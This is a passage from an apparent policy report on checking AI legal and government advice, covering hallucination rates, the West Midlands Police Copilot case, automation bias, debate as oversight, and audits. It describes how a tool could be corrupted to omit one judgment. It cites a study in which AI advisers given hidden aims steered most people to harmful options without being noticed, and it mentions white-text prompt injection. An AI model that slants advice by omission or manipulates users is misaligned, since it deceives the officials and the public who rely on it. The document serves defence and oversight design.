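*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats the invented case as the simplest of these failures. It judges a legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. For example, an English judgment may be real and accurately quoted but of little use to a police force in Scotland.

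A careless correction to a court filing can leave the cases in it misdescribed. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

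### Why missing authority is the hardest failure to catch

A legal research memo can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out a relevant case. A clerk who checks the memo's citations won't find the omission, since the missing case isn't cited.

A missing case also has many innocent explanations. The judgment may use different words from the question, or the software may have ranked it eleventh and passed on only the top ten. This makes omission attractive to anyone who wants to slant the advice, since an invented case discredits the whole tool as soon as somebody looks it up. They may be able to do it by removing one judgment from the search index, without changing the model.

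Courts are partly protected against incomplete legal research because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find any relevant case it missed. That protection is absent when the other side has no lawyer, or when a judge makes an urgent order after hearing only one party. It is also absent when a minister or police chief receives confidential legal advice, because no opposing lawyer reads it.

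### Measured error rates

The best-known hallucination rates describe products as they were in 2024, and suppliers have had two years to change those products. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which general chatbots, asked about US federal court cases, hallucinated at rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) reports that in a Stanford study from the same year, leading specialist tools from suppliers such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis hallucinated more than 17 per cent of the time, even though they searched real legal sources before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives a range of 17 to 33 per cent from the version of the Stanford study published in 2025.

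*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides more recent figures for eight research systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into factual claims and counted those that the reference material did not support.

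| Search method and model | GDPR: answers with an unsupported claim | GDPR: unsupported claims | Civil code: answers with an unsupported claim | Civil code: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 29.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% |
| Meaning, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% |

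The gap between the two kinds of rate is mostly arithmetic. With keyword search, GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained 17.9 claims on average. If 1.5 per cent of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁷·⁹ ≈ 0.24

which is close to the observed 20.1 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1.5 per cent for a system that makes an unsupported claim in one answer out of five. Buyers should ask which rate they are reading.

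The error rate also depended on the search method. Switching GPT-5 from keyword search to search by meaning raised the share of faulty GDPR answers from 20.1 to 36.2 per cent. A department therefore can't work out how often a tool errs just from knowing which model it uses.

Questions that contained a mistaken assumption were especially likely to produce errors, and Das and colleagues confirmed this on another 142 questions written by people. Questions of the kind a legal expert would ask generally produced fewer errors than the kind civil officers or citizens would ask. A police chief who asks "how do we extend the 28-day limit?" when no such limit exists is therefore at more risk of getting a wrong answer than a lawyer who asks what the limit is.

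These results need some caution, partly because the systems are not commercial products and their models are no longer the newest. A stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, should never exceed the general count, but for answers it does in five of the sixteen combinations of system and law, probably because the two counts use different reference material. More importantly for officials, the study measures only what answers assert, so an answer that left out the main contrary authority could get a perfect score.

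*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) summarises tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made subtle mistakes, such as conceding points their client didn't need to give up, dropping strong arguments from earlier filings or relying on decisions that courts had set aside.

### Two orders that federal judges withdrew

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. FedScoop reported that the rulings contained misquotations and referred to people who were not parties. Both judges later explained themselves in letters that the court administration passed to Senator Chuck Grassley.

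In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote that the intern did not have permission and violated a chambers ban on generative AI in legal research and drafting. The court issued the resulting draft on 30 June, and defence counsel reported apparent mistakes in it on 22 July. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The court issued the order on 20 July and replaced it three days later. The judge, Wingate (2025), blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

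Both judges said that their chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that these drafts went out without that review. A review procedure doesn't protect against errors if drafts can skip it. Neals had announced the ban only by word of mouth and has since put it in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case and attach it to the final version. These steps should catch invented cases, and they make misdescribed ones easier to spot. They can catch a missing case only if the second clerk looks for one.

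### The count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

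The problem seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in just over half of the fourth. He credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not many cases, all things considered.

That reading is fair for invented citations, but the count is a poor guide to the other failures. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material. Courts notice an invented case far more readily than a missing one, so if tools stopped inventing cases but kept omitting relevant ones, the omissions would not affect the total.

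### What courts ask of judges and staff

The US federal courts have guidance but few firm rules. Interim guidance from July 2025 recommends that users review and independently verify all AI output, cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the judiciary's AI task force has since prepared 30 recommendations and may present more within a year.

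In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), a judge said that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy on AI use. The article also reported that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required AI training for judges. New York appears to be an exception. Its interim policy of October 2025 limits judges and staff to approved AI products and requires training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). Formal federal rules on AI look unlikely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials are close to shelving the project.

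In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does not recommend using AI for legal research. Judges may use a chatbot to remind themselves of material they would recognise as correct, but should check the final material against authoritative legal sources. They must always read the underlying documents, and they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance also warns of prompt injection through "white text", which human readers can't see.

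Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that in June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants to help Crown Court judges with tasks including legal research. In October the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* promised strict safeguards and robust testing, and left the 2025 guidance in place. Judges in the trial may therefore receive a research tool while their guidance advises against using AI for research.

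Judges in England don't generally have to disclose their use of AI, but witnesses may soon have to. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended in October that parties declare any use of AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

Elsewhere in Europe, the requirements are still taking shape. Irish judges may use AI for some tasks (Irish Legal News, *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*). The Consultative Council of European Judges' *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) collects countries' answers to inform an opinion on AI in judicial decisions. The EU AI Act's duties for AI tools used in courts don't start until December 2027.

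English and US courts ask for verification mainly of what the AI system produced. Neither the English guidance nor the US judiciary's summary of its own guidance mentions searching for contrary authority.

### AI in rulemaking

Government agencies also research the law when they write regulations, and they have strong reasons to want help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that changed one number but took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that, as the Trump administration pursues deregulation, critics worry that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

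A US court could set aside a rule that an agency cannot explain. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency action. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to the choice. Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when issuing it, so the agency can't defend the rule with better reasons that a model produces after a lawsuit begins. Mistakes of law have also become riskier since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. Judges will now interpret for themselves the law that the AI tool researched.

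Using AI probably isn't a fault in itself. An agency that lets a model draft a rule, then checks the reasoning and can defend it, is in much the same position as one that relied on a junior lawyer. An agency is open to legal challenge if its system dropped a serious objection while sorting public comments and nobody can explain why the final rule doesn't address it.

An explanation that reads well but had nothing to do with the decision is the harder problem. When courts review the substance of a rule, Caputo observes, they often ask whether the agency's view is plausible rather than correct, and a language model can supply a plausible reason for almost anything.

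Caputo proposes three changes. Agencies would add to the official record a dossier on each AI system they used, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Some model updates would count as amending the rule that the model applies, and would require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools to a set standard. The dossier is a clear improvement, because a court can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Deference to audits is riskier, because a tool could pass a general audit even if someone had corrupted how it handles one regulation.

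### A procedure for checking a memo

The police force's legal adviser has a memo on the phone with ten citations. The following procedure takes the four failures in turn.

1. Retrieve each authority from an official source, such as the court's own website. Don't follow the tool's links, because a corrupted tool could supply its own copy. Software can do a first pass: the non-profit Free Law Project offers a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection, as Hicks explains. A citation that the service can't find may be genuine but missing from the collection, so a person should look further.
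2. Confirm the quoted passage, and read enough around it to see what the court decided. The words may come from a dissent, or from the judge's summary of an argument that the court rejected.
3. Check later treatment in a citator, and note the date of the check.
4. Run an independent search for contrary authority. A colleague who has not seen the memo should use a different database and start from the opposite conclusion: what is the best authority for making the police return the phone?
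5. Record who did each step, when, and with what search terms. Nobody should be able to send the memo on until the record is complete.

The following example uses assumed rates to show what each step contributes. The adviser's tool writes 100 such memos with 1,000 citations in total. Of these citations, 2 per cent are invented, 8 per cent misdescribe a real case and 3 per cent rely on overruled law. A quarter of the memos omit an important contrary authority. Step 1 catches every invented case, step 2 catches 80 per cent of misdescribed cases, step 3 catches 90 per cent of citations of overruled law and step 4 finds 60 per cent of missing authorities.

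| Stage | Invented | Misdescribed | Overruled | Memos missing contrary authority | Memos with at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20 | 80 | 30 | 25 | 81 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 25 | 77 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 16 | 30 | 25 | 53 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 25 | 38 |
| After step 4 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 26 |

The last column assumes that problems occur independently. Before checking, for example, the chance that a memo has ten sound citations and no important omission is (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ × 0.75, or about 19 per cent, so about 81 memos in 100 have a problem. Step 5 doesn't change any of the numbers, but it makes the other four steps harder to skip.

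Looking up the citations would have saved many lawyers from sanctions, but it reduces the number of flawed memos only from 81 to 77. Reading the cited cases reduces it much further. A second, independent search that also found 60 per cent of missing authorities would cut the remaining 10 omissions to 4, though two searchers who use the same database will tend to miss the same cases.

The table describes accidental errors. If somebody has corrupted the tool to hide one judgment, the chance that the memo they care about omits it is close to 100 per cent, not 25. Steps 1 to 3 would reveal nothing wrong. Step 4 might still reveal the judgment, but only if the colleague searches a source that the manipulator hasn't tampered with.

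### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Critics of such procedures say that checking takes as long as doing the research. Published measurements of checking time are hard to find, so the figures here are rough assumptions. If the first three steps take 20 minutes per citation, the search for contrary authority takes two hours, and drafting and record-keeping take 25 minutes, a memo with ten citations takes five hours and 45 minutes. The tool would then save a little over four hours for an adviser who would have needed ten to write the memo unaided, but no time for one who knows the field and would have needed five.

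The objection is strongest against step 4, which repeats much of the original research. But a person writing a memo unaided can also miss a case, and two searches by different routes should find more of the relevant law than one. On an important question, the tool may improve the memo rather than save time.

Spot checks are a poor way to save time. If one of a memo's ten citations is invented, an adviser who checks three at random has only a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The adviser would do better to automate the first look-up and spend the reading time on the authorities that the conclusion depends on. If there is time to check only four, the adviser can cut the memo to those four and use the remaining time to look for a case that would prove the conclusion wrong.

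## Organising human review that catches bad advice

Every check on AI advice depends on a person who can notice a fault and is willing to act on it. In 2025, false material from Microsoft's Copilot got past senior officers at West Midlands Police and into the advice behind a decision that the prime minister publicly called wrong.

### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on events at sports grounds, decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa three weeks later. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. According to the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the police had first planned for the fans to attend. The "tipping point" was their assessment of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when the club played Ajax.

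Parts of that assessment were badly wrong. The chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed eight inaccuracies in a written report that the police gave the group on 24 October. The police report described Maccabi fans throwing innocent people into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors about one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. The police report also cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

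How much of this came from Copilot is uncertain. Cooke's letter, which gives preliminary views, attributes only the fictitious match to it. The committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query, and says that a police letter of 10 October contained material from an AI search. The group decided on the ban on 16 October. The claims in the police letter could have influenced that decision, but the fictitious match could not, because it reached the group only in the later report. The group then reconsidered the ban on the basis of that report, and kept it.

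Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, twice denied to MPs that AI was involved. On 1 December he said the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the reference came from a Google search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee told them the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected the record in a letter on 12 January. The committee concluded he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier and people in the force knew the answer by then.

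AI was one cause among several. Cooke found that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police argued for it. The police asked only their Dutch counterparts about Maccabi's fans, although the club had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. They did not consult local Jewish representatives until after recommending the ban, and an officer disposed of the handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch. The police report also said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, which Guildford called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. The committee could not rule out political pressure, and adds that the force was anxious to avoid a repeat of the 2023 disorder by Legia Warsaw fans.

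Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) said it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It sees an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

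### Where a reviewer could have stopped it

| Stage | Who could have checked | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The staff member who used Copilot | Looking up the West Ham match in any fixture list |
| Drafting | The force's intelligence staff | Validating the material, some of which bypassed them |
| Approval | Senior commanders | Comparing the claims with official Dutch reports that the force had already reviewed |
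| Decision | The Safety Advisory Group | Reading the public record of events in Amsterdam |
| Evidence to MPs | Guildford and those who briefed him | Asking whoever did the research how they found the match |

In the end *The Sunday Times* obtained the police report and asked the Dutch police about it. That took no special expertise.

Adding reviewers gives more protection only if they check the advice themselves. Five reviewers who each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error would all miss it only 3 per cent of the time, but if four of them assumed that the first had checked, the error would get through 50 per cent of the time. Something like this probably happened in Birmingham, where the Home Affairs Committee thought the advisory group had been reluctant to second-guess the police. A department should therefore give each reviewer a different thing to check and record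 who checked what.

A ban on AI would not have been enough, since the committee's evidence suggests Copilot was already being used without authorisation. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports a warning from James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises councils on AI, that such tools also reach the workplace through search engines and browser plug-ins. Staff may not know they have used one.

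### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military which suggests that people are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Staff in a minister's office are in that position the night before a decision.

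The best recent experiment with future national-security staff is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). It asked 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answer after seeing it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with university experience from nine countries.

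In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

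Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they can't prove it, because the cadets knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The task is much easier to check than a policy briefing, because everything the participant needs is in the picture. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which is sensible only if such descriptions are true.

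Results from other groups are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result. This is encouraging for specialists, but less so for ministers, who make decisions on many unrelated subjects. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so reviewers may become worse at catching a tool's errors when a department buys a more reliable one.

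Experienced judges have biases of their own. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. Although the experiment doesn't show how judges respond to AI advice, it does show that a judge who overrules an AI system isn't necessarily correcting an error.

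Telling reviewers to look things up may not help either. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched an AI system's answers online and then became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Whether people notice an adviser with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice designed to win people over, unlike the wrong advice in the experiments above. The study randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI adviser, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options, talked to the adviser, and rated the options again. Some made financial choices, such as which product to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a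 conflict.

In the financial scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative adviser, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral adviser (the paper gives both figures). The psychological tactics added almost nothing, so an attacker may only need to give a model an aim, without specifying how to achieve it.

Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of those with the first manipulative adviser and 79 per cent of those with the second found it helpful. Only 13 and 29 per cent, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers never asked about motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The choices were also hypothetical, and the participants were not officials with colleagues and a file to consult. Even so, officials should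 not treat finding an adviser helpful as much evidence that it is honest.

Warnings might help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures separately whether users recognise a suspicious message and whether they still choose the option it favours. A department should also measure the two separately, because a reviewer can spot a slanted paragraph and still choose from the list of options it contains.

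### A first view, and reasons for accepting

A reviewer can write down a view before reading the AI's advice. The reviewer can then compare the two, and an auditor can later see whether the advice changed the reviewer's view. All the participants in the West Point experiment answered before they saw a recommendation, so the results can't show how much this helps. They do suggest that people who have committed to an answer may keep it even when the advice is right.

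Recording a first view also does not correct the reviewer's own bias, and confirmation bias was the main finding against West Midlands Police. It is safer to write down questions as well as an opinion. Before reading the briefing on heart monitoring, the minister's adviser could note that a decision needs three facts: how readmissions changed in similar hospitals, how many patients answered the survey, and what else the money could buy. The adviser would then notice that the briefing contains none of them.

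The reviewer should then have to give written reasons for accepting the advice. A form that asks for reasons only when someone rejects the advice makes approving it easier than rejecting it. The reasons should cite evidence from outside the AI's answer, because otherwise the reviewer can just paraphrase what the system wrote.

The reasons should also come from somebody who is free to reject the advice. On 9 October the chair of the Safety Advisory Group asked the police for a clearer rationale, and they replied with the letter of 10 October, which contained the false claims. The police were already arguing for the ban, so when asked for more justification they strengthened their argument instead of checking it more carefully.

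Written reasons can become a formality. Caputo argues that the requirements for records and explanations that have accumulated in American administrative law often take the place of checking whether a decision is right, and have made government slower and harder to understand. A department can limit the burden by asking for reasons only on serious decisions, and for only a few sentences each time.

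### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A department can test its reviewers by planting known faults in briefings and counting how many they report. A coordinator keeps a sealed list of the faults and, before the briefing reaches the minister, removes any that reviewers missed. Reviewers know that the coordinator plants faults but not where.

Suppose the health department plants 40 faults over six months. Half are false statements, and half are omissions of important evidence that is in the file.

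| Planted fault | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Missing evidence | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

A single catch rate of 58 per cent would hide how much less often reviewers catch omissions. For omissions, the catch rate d in the threshold for reliance is only about 0.3, so the minister's office in the earlier example could tolerate corrupted advice no more than about once in 7,000 briefings.

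The result also gives a rough count of the faults that nobody planted. Say that reviewers found nine genuine omissions in the same six months. If they catch genuine omissions as often as planted ones, then

genuine omissions ≈ 9 ÷ 0.30 = 30

and about 21 got through. With only 20 planted omissions the estimate is loose, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 62. To know the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, the department would need to plant around 80.

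When reviewers miss a fault, the department needs to know why. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose that comparing a sentence with its source, done properly, misses 5 per cent of false statements, and that reviewers do one comparison in five incorrectly. If an incorrect comparison catches nothing, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. More time or training could raise it to 95 per cent, but training in that check would not help reviewers catch omissions.

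An omission planted by a colleague may be easier to spot than an attacker's, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. The coordinator can make the test more realistic by copying faults from the department's threat table and from real cases. Reviewers should also mark what they think is sound, or the exercise will reward people who object to everything.

### Approval times and override rates

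Logs record how long a reviewer had a briefing open and how often reviewers reject or change the advice. Very short times are a useful warning, since nobody can check a 40-page briefing in four minutes. Longer times are weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the briefing open without reading it.

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose two offices each review 200 briefings, ten of which contain a serious planted fault, and each office rejects ten. Eight of the first office's rejections are faulty briefings, but only one of the second's is. Both offices have an override rate of 5 per cent, though the first catches 80 per cent of the faults and the second 10 per cent.

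An audit should therefore sort decisions the way Kahn and colleagues did, into good advice accepted, good advice rejected, bad advice accepted and bad advice rejected. Rejections of good advice deserve attention as well. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A department that sets a target for overrides, to show that its reviewers are paying attention, would encourage them to reject good advice.

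### A second adviser who argues the other side

A department can also commission a second adviser, human or AI, to argue against the first. Researchers on AI oversight call this arrangement debate and have compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In both arrangements, a judge who knows less than the advisers decides which answer is right.

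*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested judges who couldn't see a text that their advisers could read. When the advisers were people, debate worked better than a single consultant, and dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time. With AI advisers, there was no clear difference between the two methods. Judges were more accurate when the AI consultant was dishonest (87 per cent) than when it was honest (74 per cent), perhaps because it lied badly, which officials shouldn't expect of a current model.

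In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both sides of the debate. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. They answered once, then either read three short turns from each debater or questioned a single consultant, and then answered again.

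| Experiment | Advisers | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 48.8% (51.3% before advice) | 57.6% (41.3% before advice) |

Debate, unlike a single adviser, helped people correct mistaken beliefs. But guessing would get half the questions right, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is modest for anyone who has to act on the answers. The judges began below 50 per cent partly because the researchers recruited a balance of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic.

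Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined several people's judgements of the same debate in a weighted vote. Discussion could do harm on panels of like-minded judges, where a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Officials should probably record their votes before they discuss the case, and the panel should include people likely to disagree.

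A small AI model is a poor substitute for the human judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier study with AI judges, warned that training a model on a weak judge's verdicts about a single consultant could amplify the consultant's mistakes.

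Hearing both sides may make reviewers less accurate when the first adviser is right. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with help from a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. A department worried about rare but serious corruption might accept that trade-off, but one that wants quick answers to routine questions probably shouldn't.

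The second adviser should not see the first one's conclusion before starting work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer could inspect the evidence. Telling the reviewer to ignore earlier claims can remove helpful corrections. The second adviser could instead write an independent assessment first, then read the original and respond to it.

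The judge's task in these experiments is also easier than an official's, because one of the two answers is always correct. In the heart-monitoring case, two advisers could argue well for and against extending the scheme without either mentioning the nurse visits. The second adviser therefore needs access to the whole file and an instruction to look for missing options. If it is an AI system, it should also run on a different developer's model.

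### Do oversight rules expect too much of reviewers?

Critics of human oversight rules argue that the rules assume abilities most reviewers lack. Reviewers are supposed to understand the system, resist its influence, spot its errors and overrule it under time pressure, often on subjects where it performs better than they do. Much experimental evidence supports the critics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually lowered accuracy. Their reanalysis of a study with more encouraging results suggests that its participants did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

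On this view, a rule that puts a human in charge can be worse than no rule. It lets an agency approve a weak system on the assumption that someone will catch its mistakes, and leaves that person to take the blame. The West Midlands case closely fits this description, since a staff member and several officers now face a conduct investigation, while the process allowed research to reach the advisory group without validation.

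Defenders of human review can reply that an organisation can measure and improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A department can change all three. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of a safeguard against tampering. A reviewer who slightly lowers the quality of routine advice may still be worth having if they are the only person likely to notice that one country's evidence keeps disappearing.

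The reply is convincing for errors that a reviewer can see, but so far mostly unproven for omissions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of reliance on AI, found that the studies depend heavily on lay participants and that about a third simulated the AI system. A department therefore can't use a catch rate from such studies and has to measure its own. If its reviewers still miss seven omissions in ten after it has redesigned the process, it should stop counting their review as protection against omissions and have someone search the file independently before any serious decision.

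## Choosing an auditor and the access it needs

A department whose reviewers miss seven in ten omissions needs evidence about the system itself, most of which the supplier holds. No supplier will open its training records and internal messages to every customer. An outside auditor can read them on the customers' behalf, but only if it has enough access and no strong incentive to overlook problems.

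### How an audit differs from a test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification. Evaluation measures something about a model or a company, such as how often the model gives false answers. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as one about how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, outside experts do both, with deep access to information the company doesn't publish.

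A tester examining the corrupted heart-monitoring model would send it device appraisals and count the missing comparison groups. An auditor could also ask for a list of fine-tuning runs, notice the one on 3 February, and find out who started it, who approved it and what the data contained. That might expose the tampering even if no test question triggered it.

An AI company's own staff have the access needed to audit its model, but they also have an interest in a good result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks, or to sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside auditors are under less pressure but usually see only the public product. Publishing everything about the model would not solve this problem, because some details would help attackers and few customers could interpret the rest. One good audit could also serve every department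 that uses the model.

The department must still make sure the auditor examines the right claim. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Tampering by an intruder belongs under information security, which includes sabotage. A loyalty that the company's own leaders ordered is harder to place because they would have intended it, although an auditor could treat it as a danger of large-scale harm. Slanted advice doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories. A department concerned about these problems should require the supplier to state its claims about them in the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, particularly for health and defence.

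### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit could mean three weeks of sending questions to a model or three years inside the company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access allowed at the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
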